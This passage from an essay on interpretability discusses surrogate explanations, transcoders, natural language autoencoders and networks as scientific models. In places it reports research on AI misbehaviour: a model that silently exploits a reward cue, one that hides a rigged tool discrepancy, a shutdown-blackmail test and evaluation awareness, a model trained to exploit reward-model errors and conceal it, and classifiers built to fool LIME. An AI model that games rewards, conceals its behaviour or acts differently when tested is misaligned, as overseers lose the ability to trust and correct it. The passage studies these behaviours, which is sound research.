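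We could also accept the whole equivalence class and report what its members have in common. Méloux and colleagues list twelve matches for the XOR network, spread over four formulas. In all twelve, the same unit carries $a$ AND $b$ or its negation, while either of the other two units in that layer can carry $a$ OR $b$. The finding that this unit computes AND or its negation therefore doesn't depend on which match we prefer. But it does depend on the tests. In the circuit-first search, which interpreted units using ordinary inputs instead of patches, the same unit could also be interpreted as computing NOR. In a large network nobody can list the whole class, so we can check only whether the explanations found so far agree.

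Finally, we can stop asking for a unique explanation and judge each one by its usefulness. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as tools for prediction and control. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar programme of "pragmatic interpretability". The team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on practical safety problems and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

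If we judge explanations only by their usefulness, we give up the claim to know how the network really works. That may not matter to someone who wants to steer a network and can check the results, but it matters more to someone who needs to predict what the network will do in situations she can't test. For example, researchers can test a lie detector only on lies they already know about. If two explanations of how a network lies do equally well on those, their usefulness so far gives us no reason to trust one over the other on a lie that nobody has noticed.

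## Can a simpler stand-in explain the network?

An explanation that only has to be useful doesn't have to describe the network's own parts. A researcher can build a surrogate, a second system that is easier to follow, check that it behaves like the network, and study it instead. The surrogate might stand in for the whole network, its behaviour near one input, or the calculation at a few layers.

### A straight line near one input

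LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one output at a time. Suppose a bank's network has rejected a loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different income in one and a different debt in another, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum of these variables to the network's outputs, giving the most importance to the copies most like the original. LIME presents the variables with the largest weights to the user as the reasons for the decision. For a photograph, LIME makes the altered copies by greying out patches of the image. In one demonstration, this showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

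To see what such a fit leaves out, suppose the network computes $f(x) = x^2$ and we want to explain its output at $x = 1$. The inputs 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give 0.81, 1 and 1.21. The best straight line through these points has a slope of (1.21 − 0.81)/0.2 = 2, and it misses none of them by more than 0.007. We can do the same at 0 and −1:

| Input to explain | Outputs at 0.1 below, at and 0.1 above the input | Slope | What a user might conclude |
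|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81, 1, 1.21 | 2 | Raising $x$ raises the output |
| 0 | 0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0 | $x$ makes no difference |
| −1 | 1.21, 1, 0.81 | −2 | Raising $x$ lowers the output |

Each line fits well locally, but none shows that the network squares its input. At $x = 3$, the line fitted near 1 gives about 5, while the network gives 9. The line at 0 is the most misleading, because it is flat and so suggests that $x$ has no effect, even though $x$ is the network's only input.

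If we knew the slope at enough points, we could notice that it is always $2x$ and work out the rule, apart from a constant. This is easy with one variable, but a network that takes photographs as input has many thousands of variables.

### Explanation or rationalisation?

Critics think that surrogates give us only rationalisations of what networks do, like the more respectable reasons people give for decisions they made on another basis. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate can use a different calculation from the network's, as when a straight line approximates a squaring function. A surrogate that is simpler than the network will also disagree with it somewhere, and if it never did, we could use the surrogate and discard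 the network. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original system about 85% of the time.

The philosopher Will Fleisher, whose view Sullivan discusses, replies that scientists explain things with false models all the time. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result, so the law shows which quantities matter. A deliberate falsehood that helps people understand its target like this is called an idealisation. Fleisher thinks a LIME surrogate is likewise an idealised model of another model, the network. His reasons are that a weighted sum is simple, that a weight of zero indicates a variable that makes little difference, and that the fit isolates one causal pattern among the many in the network.

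This is a good answer to the complaint that surrogates are false, but it doesn't show that LIME's falsehoods are harmless. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. That assumption was also a deliberate simplification, but it put too much blame on farms, and the institute later removed it.

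### Telling a good idealisation from a deceptive one

Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to what we are explaining. She offers three ways to turn this standard into a test. In each, $b$ is the network and $e$ is the surrogate.

The first test, which she calls map, requires that $b(x) = e(x)$ for every input $x$. The second, elimination, concerns the variables that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. If $X$ is the full set of input variables and $I_e$ is the irrelevant ones, then removing any of them should leave the network's decision unchanged:

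$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I_e$$

The third, prob, weakens either of these by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

Elimination is the most interesting of the three, because it checks which variables the surrogate relies on as well as its outputs. Suppose the bank's network approves anyone with a high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. A method that changes one variable at a time will find that neither matters. Removing both leads to a rejection, so the explanation fails the test. But with 20 supposedly irrelevant variables, there are about a million sets to remove. We also have to decide what removing an income means, just as we have to decide whether an ablation sets a unit to zero or to its average.

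LIME and SHAP both fail the map test. SHAP is a related method that divides the credit for an output among the input variables, the way game theorists divide winnings among players. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test, but she thinks both methods would often fail it. She suggests a good idealisation may have to pass both tests.

The map test seems too strict for a local method. LIME's line at $x = 1$ is meant to describe the network only near 1, and the ideal gas law would fail the test too, because it is inaccurate at high pressure. Physicists can use the law safely because they know roughly where it stops working. Applying both tests within a stated range of inputs would be fairer, though a customer who receives a list of important variables from a bank usually isn't told the range.

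The purpose of the explanation also matters. Some methods look for the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, so that a rejected applicant knows what to do next time. If the applicant's race made the biggest difference, this advice has to leave it out because the applicant can't change it. "Pay off some debt" might then be good advice but a deceptive explanation. Good advice also has to account for the side effects of following it. Paying off a debt may reduce the applicant's savings, for example, and the network's calculation may ignore that connection.

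### Inputs that the surrogate was not fitted to

A surrogate can agree closely with a network on the inputs used to fit it and still be wrong about others. The line that fits $x^2$ near 1, for example, is far off for inputs far from 1. The problem is less obvious with LIME, which fits its surrogate to altered copies that can be unlike any real application. Changing only the age might produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

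In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that behave one way on real inputs and another way on the altered copies LIME uses. A lender could use this trick to reject real applicants by race while judging the copies by an innocent variable. LIME would fit the network's outputs on the copies and present the innocent variable as the reason. Honest developers could run into a milder form of this problem, because training a network on real applicants doesn't determine how it will treat copies that describe impossible ones.

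Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Slack and colleagues designed an attack on LIME that didn't work on SHAP, but their attack on SHAP also affected LIME. Also, nobody has a rule for combining explanations that disagree.

The same difficulty arises beyond simple surrogates. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps to match an algorithm to a language network, and the maps worked on one set of names but failed on others. In both cases, more tests of the original kind would only have confirmed the match.

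### When the target is another model

Some surrogates cover all of a system's inputs, not just those close to a particular input. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez discusses the simplest of these, such as short lists of if-then rules and small decision trees. He compares them with toy models in science, which are very simple, heavily idealised representations like the ideal gas law. He points out that in science the toy model and the more complex model have the same target, whereas a surrogate's target is the complex model itself. The ideal gas law and the more accurate van der Waals equation both describe gases, so if they disagree, we can check them by measuring a gas.

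A good surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes. If a network wrongly treats everyone over 60 as a bad credit risk, a surrogate that treats them fairly is a worse explanation of the network, even if it predicts loan repayment better.

Páez seems to lose track of this in one of his own examples. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to produce a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, yet it did about as well as random forests (large collections of decision trees) that used 64 variables. But they fitted it to the court cases, not to the outputs of a forest. Suppose the checklist and a forest are each right about 80 defendants out of 100. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 40. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the forest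 relies on age and previous failures to appear. It is better evidence for Rudin's advice to use the simple system in the first place.

The decision tree by Bastani and colleagues is a clearer case of a surrogate, because they extracted it from a random forest that classified patients by diabetes risk. The tree was less accurate than the forest. People who used the tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a list of rules.

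Páez also argues that surrogates don't fit either of the usual kinds of idealisation. A Galilean idealisation is a simplification that scientists intend to remove when they have better mathematics or faster computers. If we removed every simplification from a surrogate, we would get the original network back. An Aristotelian idealisation keeps the factors that make the difference and leaves out the rest. Páez thinks this requires a single correct set of factors, whereas many different surrogates can be equally accurate. He concludes that a surrogate is a tool whose value depends on whether it helps particular people to use and influence the network.

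We can test surrogates by experimenting on the network. This weakens the argument about Aristotelian idealisation, in which Páez says that there is no known ground truth for judging surrogates. Suppose one surrogate uses age and another uses years of employment, and the two are equally accurate because older applicants have usually worked for longer. We can change each variable while holding the other fixed and see which affects the network's output. Several surrogates might pass such tests, but the tests would rule out others.

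If a surrogate's value depends on whether it helps people, researchers need to test it on people. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, and only 36 of them included a user study.

### The Dallas experiment

LIME could show which words in a prompt affect a language network's answer, but not how the network computes that answer. To study this, researchers have built surrogates for the network's internal calculations.

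One kind of stand-in uses a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder turns an activation into a few active features, but it uses them to predict what one of the network's feed-forward blocks would compute from that activation, rather than to rebuild the activation itself. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers. Researchers replace the original blocks with the transcoder to get a replacement model, in which they can label the features and trace how the features affect one another.

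*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language network made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin", which suggested that the network had first determined the state and then its capital.

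So far, this was a finding about the surrogate. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas feature in the original network and put in one for California, and the network answered "Sacramento".

The researchers manipulated features identified by the surrogate, but the network itself produced the answer. If the surrogate had misrepresented the calculation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best standard available, but note that it still depends on the surrogate, because the transcoder determined which features the researchers could manipulate.

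The result supports the claim that the edited activation affects which state's capital the network gives. It is less direct evidence for the rest of the graph, such as the step from Dallas to Texas. To check whether the edit changed the state or only made "Sacramento" more likely, we could ask for the state's largest city instead. If the edit changed the state, the same edit should change the answer from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

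### Descriptions in plain English

Making an attribution graph takes a lot of human work for each prompt. A tool that wrote out what an activation contains would be much easier to use.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a tool. The tool has two parts, both made from copies of the network under study. The verbaliser receives an activation where it would normally receive a word's embedding, and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only the description and estimates the original activation.

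If the two parts start as exact copies of the network, the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After that, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbaliser when the reconstructor's estimate was close to the original, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

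$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the estimate, $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 when finished.

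Suppose a network produces only two activations, (1, 0) for text about dogs and (0, 1) for text about tax. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor turns "dogs" into (0.75, 0.25) and "tax" into (0.25, 0.75), each estimate has a squared error of 0.125, so the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. If the verbaliser instead wrote "tax" for the dog activation and "dogs" for the tax activation, a reconstructor trained with it would learn the swapped labels, and the FVE would still be 0.75. Descriptions can therefore score well by distinguishing activations, whether or not they are true. Only the initial training and the penalty push the verbaliser towards writing "dogs" for the dog activation.

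Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. To test for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the words, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because the reversed code for dogs and tax would also survive translation.

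### What the case studies confirmed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, and checked each finding in some other way.

In one case, an early version of the network sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English without their replies. This evidence doesn't depend on the autoencoder, so it strongly confirms that the descriptions had pointed in the right direction. It is less clear that the network had formed a view about the user's native language, as the descriptions suggested.

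In another case, the network had to use a calculator tool on a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the network reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph was consistent with this, but it was a second interpretation of the same run, not an intervention.

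Two other cases did involve interventions. In one, the network was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words in a description to mouse words and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the network's activation. With a strong enough edit, the network ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

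In the last case, the prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The network nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and made the corresponding edit to the activation, and the network then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not have to include "odd" or any odd number, whereas adding anything to do with mice might make the word "mouse" more likely.

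Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to show that the description captured the network's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but think it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain output. They seem right. The edit shows that information about the reward matters to the output, but calling that information a belief adds a claim that the experiment didn't test.

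### Identifying an activation without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld object more generally to testing explanations by reconstruction. A description must identify an activation for the reconstructor to recover it, but it need not be right about what the activation does. They imagine a description whose first half says that the activation occurs with apologetic words such as "sorry", and whose second half says that the network is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough for the reconstruction. We could delete the second half, or replace it with a claim that the network is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might hardly change. Any change would occur because the new wording moved the estimate closer to the original activation or further from it, not because the claim was true or false.

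The Dallas experiment illustrates the same point. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain why the network answered "Austin". A reconstructor that recovered only Texas from each description would score both equally.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had partly tested the descriptions claim by claim. Removing a true claim about the input text hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. But the differences were noisy, and Šekrst and Geld think they reflect how close a claim is to the topic, not whether it is true. They also point out that if the score rewarded true claims, false ones should have become rarer during training, but their rate stayed roughly the same. All of the claims tested were about the input text, so the experiment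 couldn't test the descriptions' claims about the network's processing.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a report on experiments from the summer of 2026, tested how much a high score depends on the descriptions being true. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language network, starting one with Claude's normal summaries and the other with summaries Claude had been told to make false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in the resulting descriptions were true of the text.

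| Initial summaries | Final FVE | True claims before reinforcement learning (%) | True claims afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The autoencoder that began with false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although hardly any of the claims in its summaries were true. Training for better reconstruction also made the normal autoencoder's summaries less accurate.

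This doesn't mean that the false descriptions were arbitrary. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims also tended to be on related topics. This is just what Šekrst and Geld's argument would lead us to expect, since a description can contain enough to identify an activation while most of what it says is wrong. (The reinforcement learning did remove some things. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that is always the same can't help to tell activations apart.)

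The rates for Qwen are a poor guide to larger networks. In the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was only 0.61. Based on results like these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes, trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby words, and treating the whole output as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

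Šekrst and Geld agree with this advice but think it helps least where people need it most. Researchers can check why a network answered in Russian by looking at its training data, but there may be no comparable check for whether a network is hiding a goal. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of each description that identifies the activation from the part about what it does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. One such test is to edit a claim about the activation's role, reconstruct the activation from both versions of the description, and steer the network with the difference, as in the reward experiment. If editing the claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the FVE is no evidence for the claim.

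### Did the network know it was being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a network behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the network learns that the engineer planning to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' transcript never mentioned a test. But a description of one of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

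To measure this more systematically, they took 50 random words from each of the network's responses and counted the response as aware if the description for any of those words mentioned being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten, the network never mentioned a test in its own writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

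The percentages depend heavily on the number of words sampled. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware after 50 descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful only for comparisons, and that a score of 20% doesn't mean the network believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the network openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 sampled words often missed the relevant passage.

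Nobody can observe whether the network believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should. The measure was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the network towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered it away. It stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab.

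Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way, even if the network had no belief about being tested.

The reply works well against the comparison with ordinary use and the rewritten prompts, since both change the format. It works less well against the steering, because the researchers found the steering direction by comparing a prompt that said the network was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. The direction should therefore have more to do with testing than with multiple-choice questions. But adding it to an activation may introduce only the concept of a test, and a description that mentions a test would then be accurate without showing that the network believed it was being tested. Chalmers draws this distinction between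 a concept and an attitude to a proposition.

One could separate format from belief by varying them independently. One prompt could be a multiple-choice question that a student says she pasted from her homework. Another could be a natural-sounding message, sent after telling the network that a test was coming. If the descriptions mention testing only for the second prompt, the multiple-choice format doesn't explain why they mention it.

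### A network with a planted secret

In a final experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a network whose hidden behavior they already knew. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Its training data included invented documents describing these errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent built on another language model had to find out why the trained network behaved oddly.

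Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes found the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder's training text contained none of the invented documents, so the result is also some evidence that the method can work on material unlike its training text.

However, both halves of the autoencoder began as copies of the network with the secret. The verbaliser could have learned about the reward model's errors from the invented documents before it became a verbaliser, and mentioned them without reading them from an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as drawing out knowledge that the network already had. An auditor who wants to know what a network has learned may not care much whether the knowledge came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights, but the difference matters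 to someone who wants to know what the network was representing when it added chocolate to a recipe.

Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced text about reward models. Those trained on a later layer produced text about particular biases but not about reward models. If the text had come only from the verbaliser's weights, the choice of layer should have made less difference. A more direct check would be to run the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5, which was never trained on the invented documents. Any mention of the reward model's errors would then have to come from the verbaliser.

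## What can hidden layers tell us about the world?

Unlike an auditor, who studies a network's activations to learn about the network, a chemist who trains one on thousands of compounds usually wants to learn about the compounds. She uses the network as a scientific model, so a finding about its hidden layers is useful to her only if she can learn something about materials from it. Whether she can depends partly on what makes one thing a model of another.

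### What connects a model to its target

Philosophers of science give two kinds of answer, which Kieval calls substantive and deflationary in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. On a substantive account, some objective relation between the model and its target explains why we can learn about the target from the model. Ronald Giere and Michael Weisberg take that relation to be similarity. Bas van Fraassen takes it to be a mapping that preserves structure, as when the order of stations on a metro map matches their order along the line. R. I. G. Hughes, Contessa, and Roman Frigg and James Nguyen take it to be denotation, in which parts of the model stand for parts of the target.

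Similarity alone isn't enough for representation, because it runs in both directions. A city resembles its map as much as the map resembles the city, but the city doesn't represent the map. Most defenders of similarity therefore add the intentions of the people who use the model. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, points out that intentions alone would let a model represent whatever its user wanted it to. Someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing a map of Lisbon, not turning it into a bad map of Brussels. Ruyant concludes that a model's target depends on norms about what it is appropriate to use the model to reason about.

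His view is a deflationary one. Deflationists such as Mauricio Suárez deny that any special relation lies behind representation, and look instead at the practices that entitle people to draw conclusions about the target. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord list five entitlements that scientists need. The formula for a pendulum's swing, $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, illustrates them:

| Entitlement | What scientists need | Example |
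|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The conclusion follows from the model | If $L$ is 1 metre, $T$ is about 2 seconds |
| Characterisation | The model's parts have a meaning in terms of the target | $L$ is the length of the string and $T$ the time for a full swing |
| Relevance | The model can answer the question despite its idealisations | Air resistance hardly affects a single swing |
| Measurement | There is a justified way to obtain the values | A ruler gives $L$, and earlier experiments give $g$ |
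| No defeaters | No known fact undermines the conclusion | The pendulum doesn't swing so widely that the formula fails |

### The missing meanings

Kieval thinks ordinary networks fail at characterisation. Scientists can run a network to derive a prediction, and they know how the inputs were measured, but they have no agreed way to interpret the parts in between. Boge had similarly complained that a network's inner structure is not conceptually rich enough for anyone to reason from one of its elements to an aspect of the world.

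Simpler statistical models are easier to interpret. Suppose we predict a basketball player's points per game by adding a multiple of her height to a multiple of her weight. The multiplier for height is the number of extra points we expect per centimetre, among players of the same weight. The XOR network has no such number, because raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is 0 and lowers it by 1 if $x_2$ is 1. With two inputs we can describe both cases, but nobody can describe every case for a network with millions of weights.

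Kieval argues that interpretability doesn't supply the missing meanings, because probes and patching are directed at the wrong target. They may show that a network uses information about some feature of the world, which helps to explain the network, but they don't yet give scientists a representation to reason with. This seems right about current practice, but it could change. If a direction passed enough tests, chemists could agree to read it as standing for a certain quantity, and that agreement would be a first step towards characterisation.

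Sullivan is more optimistic. On Kieval's account, she thinks networks represent their targets the way highly idealised toy models do. She discusses, for example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The evidence connecting the model to how people really choose where to live is what matters, not how someone programs it or whether its users could follow the code. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and thinks it is a greater obstacle to understanding than opacity.

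The analogy supports the claim that a network as a whole can have a target. It gives less support to the claim that we can learn from the network's insides, because Schelling's lesson comes from a rule we can state. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, make a related point about AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Much good evidence links AlphaFold2 to real proteins, so its link uncertainty is low. Yet we don't learn from it how proteins fold. Boge and Mosig cite a distinction that Räz and Claus Beisbart draw between understanding a subject, such as the range of protein structures, and understanding why something happens. AlphaFold2's predictions help with the first kind of understanding much more than the second.

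### A whole with a target

Duede places scientific models on a scale from fine-grained models, in which most parts have a meaning in terms of the target, to highly idealised ones. An example of a highly idealised model is the lattice gas automaton, which physicists have used to study how fluids flow. It simulates flow in discrete time steps on a two-dimensional grid. It reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but someone who took the grid as a description of what fluids are made of would reach false conclusions. Duede thinks that networks belong near the idealised end of the scale. The whole network represents its target, but we have no good general reason to believe that its units or layers represent parts of the target.

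Duede considers two groups of arguments for such a belief. The first appeals to composition, the idea that each layer builds more abstract concepts out of the previous layer's simpler ones. One version compares networks to the visual cortex, which also has layers that detect increasingly complex things. Duede replies that the cortex has about ten times as many backward connections as forward ones, while the feed-forward networks he considers have no backward connections. Another version relies on heat maps that show which parts of a photograph mattered to a network's answer. If a map highlights an eagle's beak and white head, the argument infers that the network has composed "eagle" from them. But heat maps fit several interpretations, and networks often rely on things like the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs.

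A third version relies on the fact that a network is, mathematically, a composition of functions. Duede answers that this would at most make each layer a representation of the layer before. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a photograph of the painting, not of the orchard. Information about the orchard may survive, but this isn't guaranteed, and changes to an image too small for people to see can completely change a network's answer.

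The second group of arguments appeals to the idea that representations are distributed across units. In one version, each unit stands for a broad category, and an activation picks out a thing by the overlap between categories, as "mammal" and "carnivore" together narrow down an animal. Duede objects that this assumes the units have meanings, which is what the argument was supposed to show. In another version, every unit helps represent everything. This gives little reason to expect a unit to have a stable content of its own, because changing any weight alters what all of the units contribute, and retraining the network could give a unit a different role.

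These replies answer arguments that start from what networks are like in general, but they don't rule out evidence about a particular network. Duede asks for a justification that doesn't already assume fine-grained representation, and the Othello experiments come close to providing one, because editing the direction for a disc changed the network's moves as the rules would require. But Nanda and colleagues could find those directions only because they already knew the state of the board.

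### From clusters of elements to chemistry

Chemists who used ElemNet also already knew the answer from the periodic table. The developers took the clusters of elements in its first layer as a sign that it had learned chemistry, and they compared it with image networks, in which each layer is supposed to learn more complex features than the last. Duede sees this as the argument from composition again, and thinks it turns a claim about the network into a claim about chemistry.

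A more modest inference from the clusters does seem sound. ElemNet's input lists how much of each element a compound contains, but not the element's group or period. Each element has its own list of weights into the first layer. If two elements have nearly the same list, replacing one with the other in any compound leaves the first layer's activation nearly unchanged, so the prediction normally changes little too. If the network's predictions are accurate for both compounds, the two elements must affect formation enthalpy in nearly the same way.

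That is a conclusion about nature, and it doesn't require any part of the layer to stand for "group number". (The layer might equally well be said to track the number of outer electrons, which largely determines an element's group.) The evidence for the conclusion doesn't depend on the hidden layer either. A chemist can use the layer to choose what to test, then do the testing with quantities whose meaning she already knows, by swapping the elements in the input, comparing the predictions, and measuring some of the compounds.

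### Building theory into the network

Kieval thinks scientists can make up for some of the missing meaning when they design a network. AlphaFold2's designers adapted its attention mechanism so that the estimated distances between amino acids would respect the triangle inequality. Under this rule, if A is 3 units from B and B is 4 units from C, then A can't be more than 7 units from C. Kieval calls such a choice indirect characterisation. The designers don't have to say what any hidden unit means, but they have used their knowledge of the target to limit what the network can learn. This gives them some reason, which later evidence could overturn, to think that its hidden layers track real structure.

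The proposal explains why scientists might trust one network more than another that has been equally accurate so far. It is less helpful for interpreting a hidden layer. The triangle inequality holds for distances between any objects. Building it into AlphaFold2 therefore helps make the network's distances geometrically consistent, but doesn't reveal what makes a protein fold.

Kieval also concludes that networks function as scientific representations only when their design encodes theory, which seems too strong. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a set of 32 networks that predicted global weather only slightly less well than a leading conventional model, although their developers had used almost no knowledge of meteorology. A long record of successful forecasts would also be a reason to trust these networks. Elsewhere Kieval says that a generic design offers weaker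 warrant, which is easier to accept.

### From a forecast to an explanation

Suppose one of these networks correctly predicts a thunderstorm. The meteorologist now knows that there will be a storm, but Beisbart argues that to understand why, she would need an explanation that is largely correct, that she accepts with good reason, and that she can use to work out what would happen in slightly different conditions. The network's weights might contain a largely correct explanation, but scientists typically don't know whether they do, so they can't accept the explanation or reason with it.

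Beisbart allows that a network can still contribute to a longer investigation. Boge and Mosig describe one way it can do so without anyone examining its inner workings. Particle physicists trained networks to separate the signal of interest from background events. When they gave a network extra quantities calculated from physical theory, its performance hardly improved. This alone could mean either that the network had already extracted equivalent information from the data or that the information was useless. In related work, physicists statistically removed such information from the data, and performance collapsed. So the information was useful, and the network had been extracting it without help.

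Boge and Mosig use this case to distinguish what a network has learned from how it learned or stored it. The physicists found out what the network had learned without finding out how it had learned or stored it. This may be enough for someone studying the world rather than the network, since she wants to know which patterns in the data matter and can then look for whatever produces them. Boge and Mosig add that she should treat any resulting explanation like other scientific explanations and make it testable.

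### Chess ideas that people could learn

Physicists already had names for the quantities in these experiments. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for knowledge that people didn't yet have. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It combines a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search through possible continuations.

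They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in one of the network's layers, and found each direction by solving

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold}$$

Schut and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. This sets most entries to zero, so that the direction contains as little irrelevant information as possible. The constraints tie the direction to a concept. Some concepts concern a single position, but they were most interested in concepts that motivate a plan, and they looked for these in sequences of positions.

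They then discarded most of what they found. A direction counted as new only if it contained information that was present in the activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from the activations from human games. They checked that the human games were the more varied inputs, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference. A direction counted as teachable only if it helped another AI system that lacked the concept do better on a task.

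For each surviving concept, they picked chess positions that illustrated it. In one, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the kingside. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at finding them, and their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans.

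This is better evidence of learning from a hidden layer than the clusters in ElemNet, because the test didn't depend on recognising something familiar. Nor did anyone have to say what a direction stood for, since the grandmasters worked out the idea from examples. But there were only four of them, and comparing them with their own earlier performance can't fully separate the effect of a concept from that of practice or of getting used to AlphaZero's style. One could check by giving other grandmasters equally strong AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concept.

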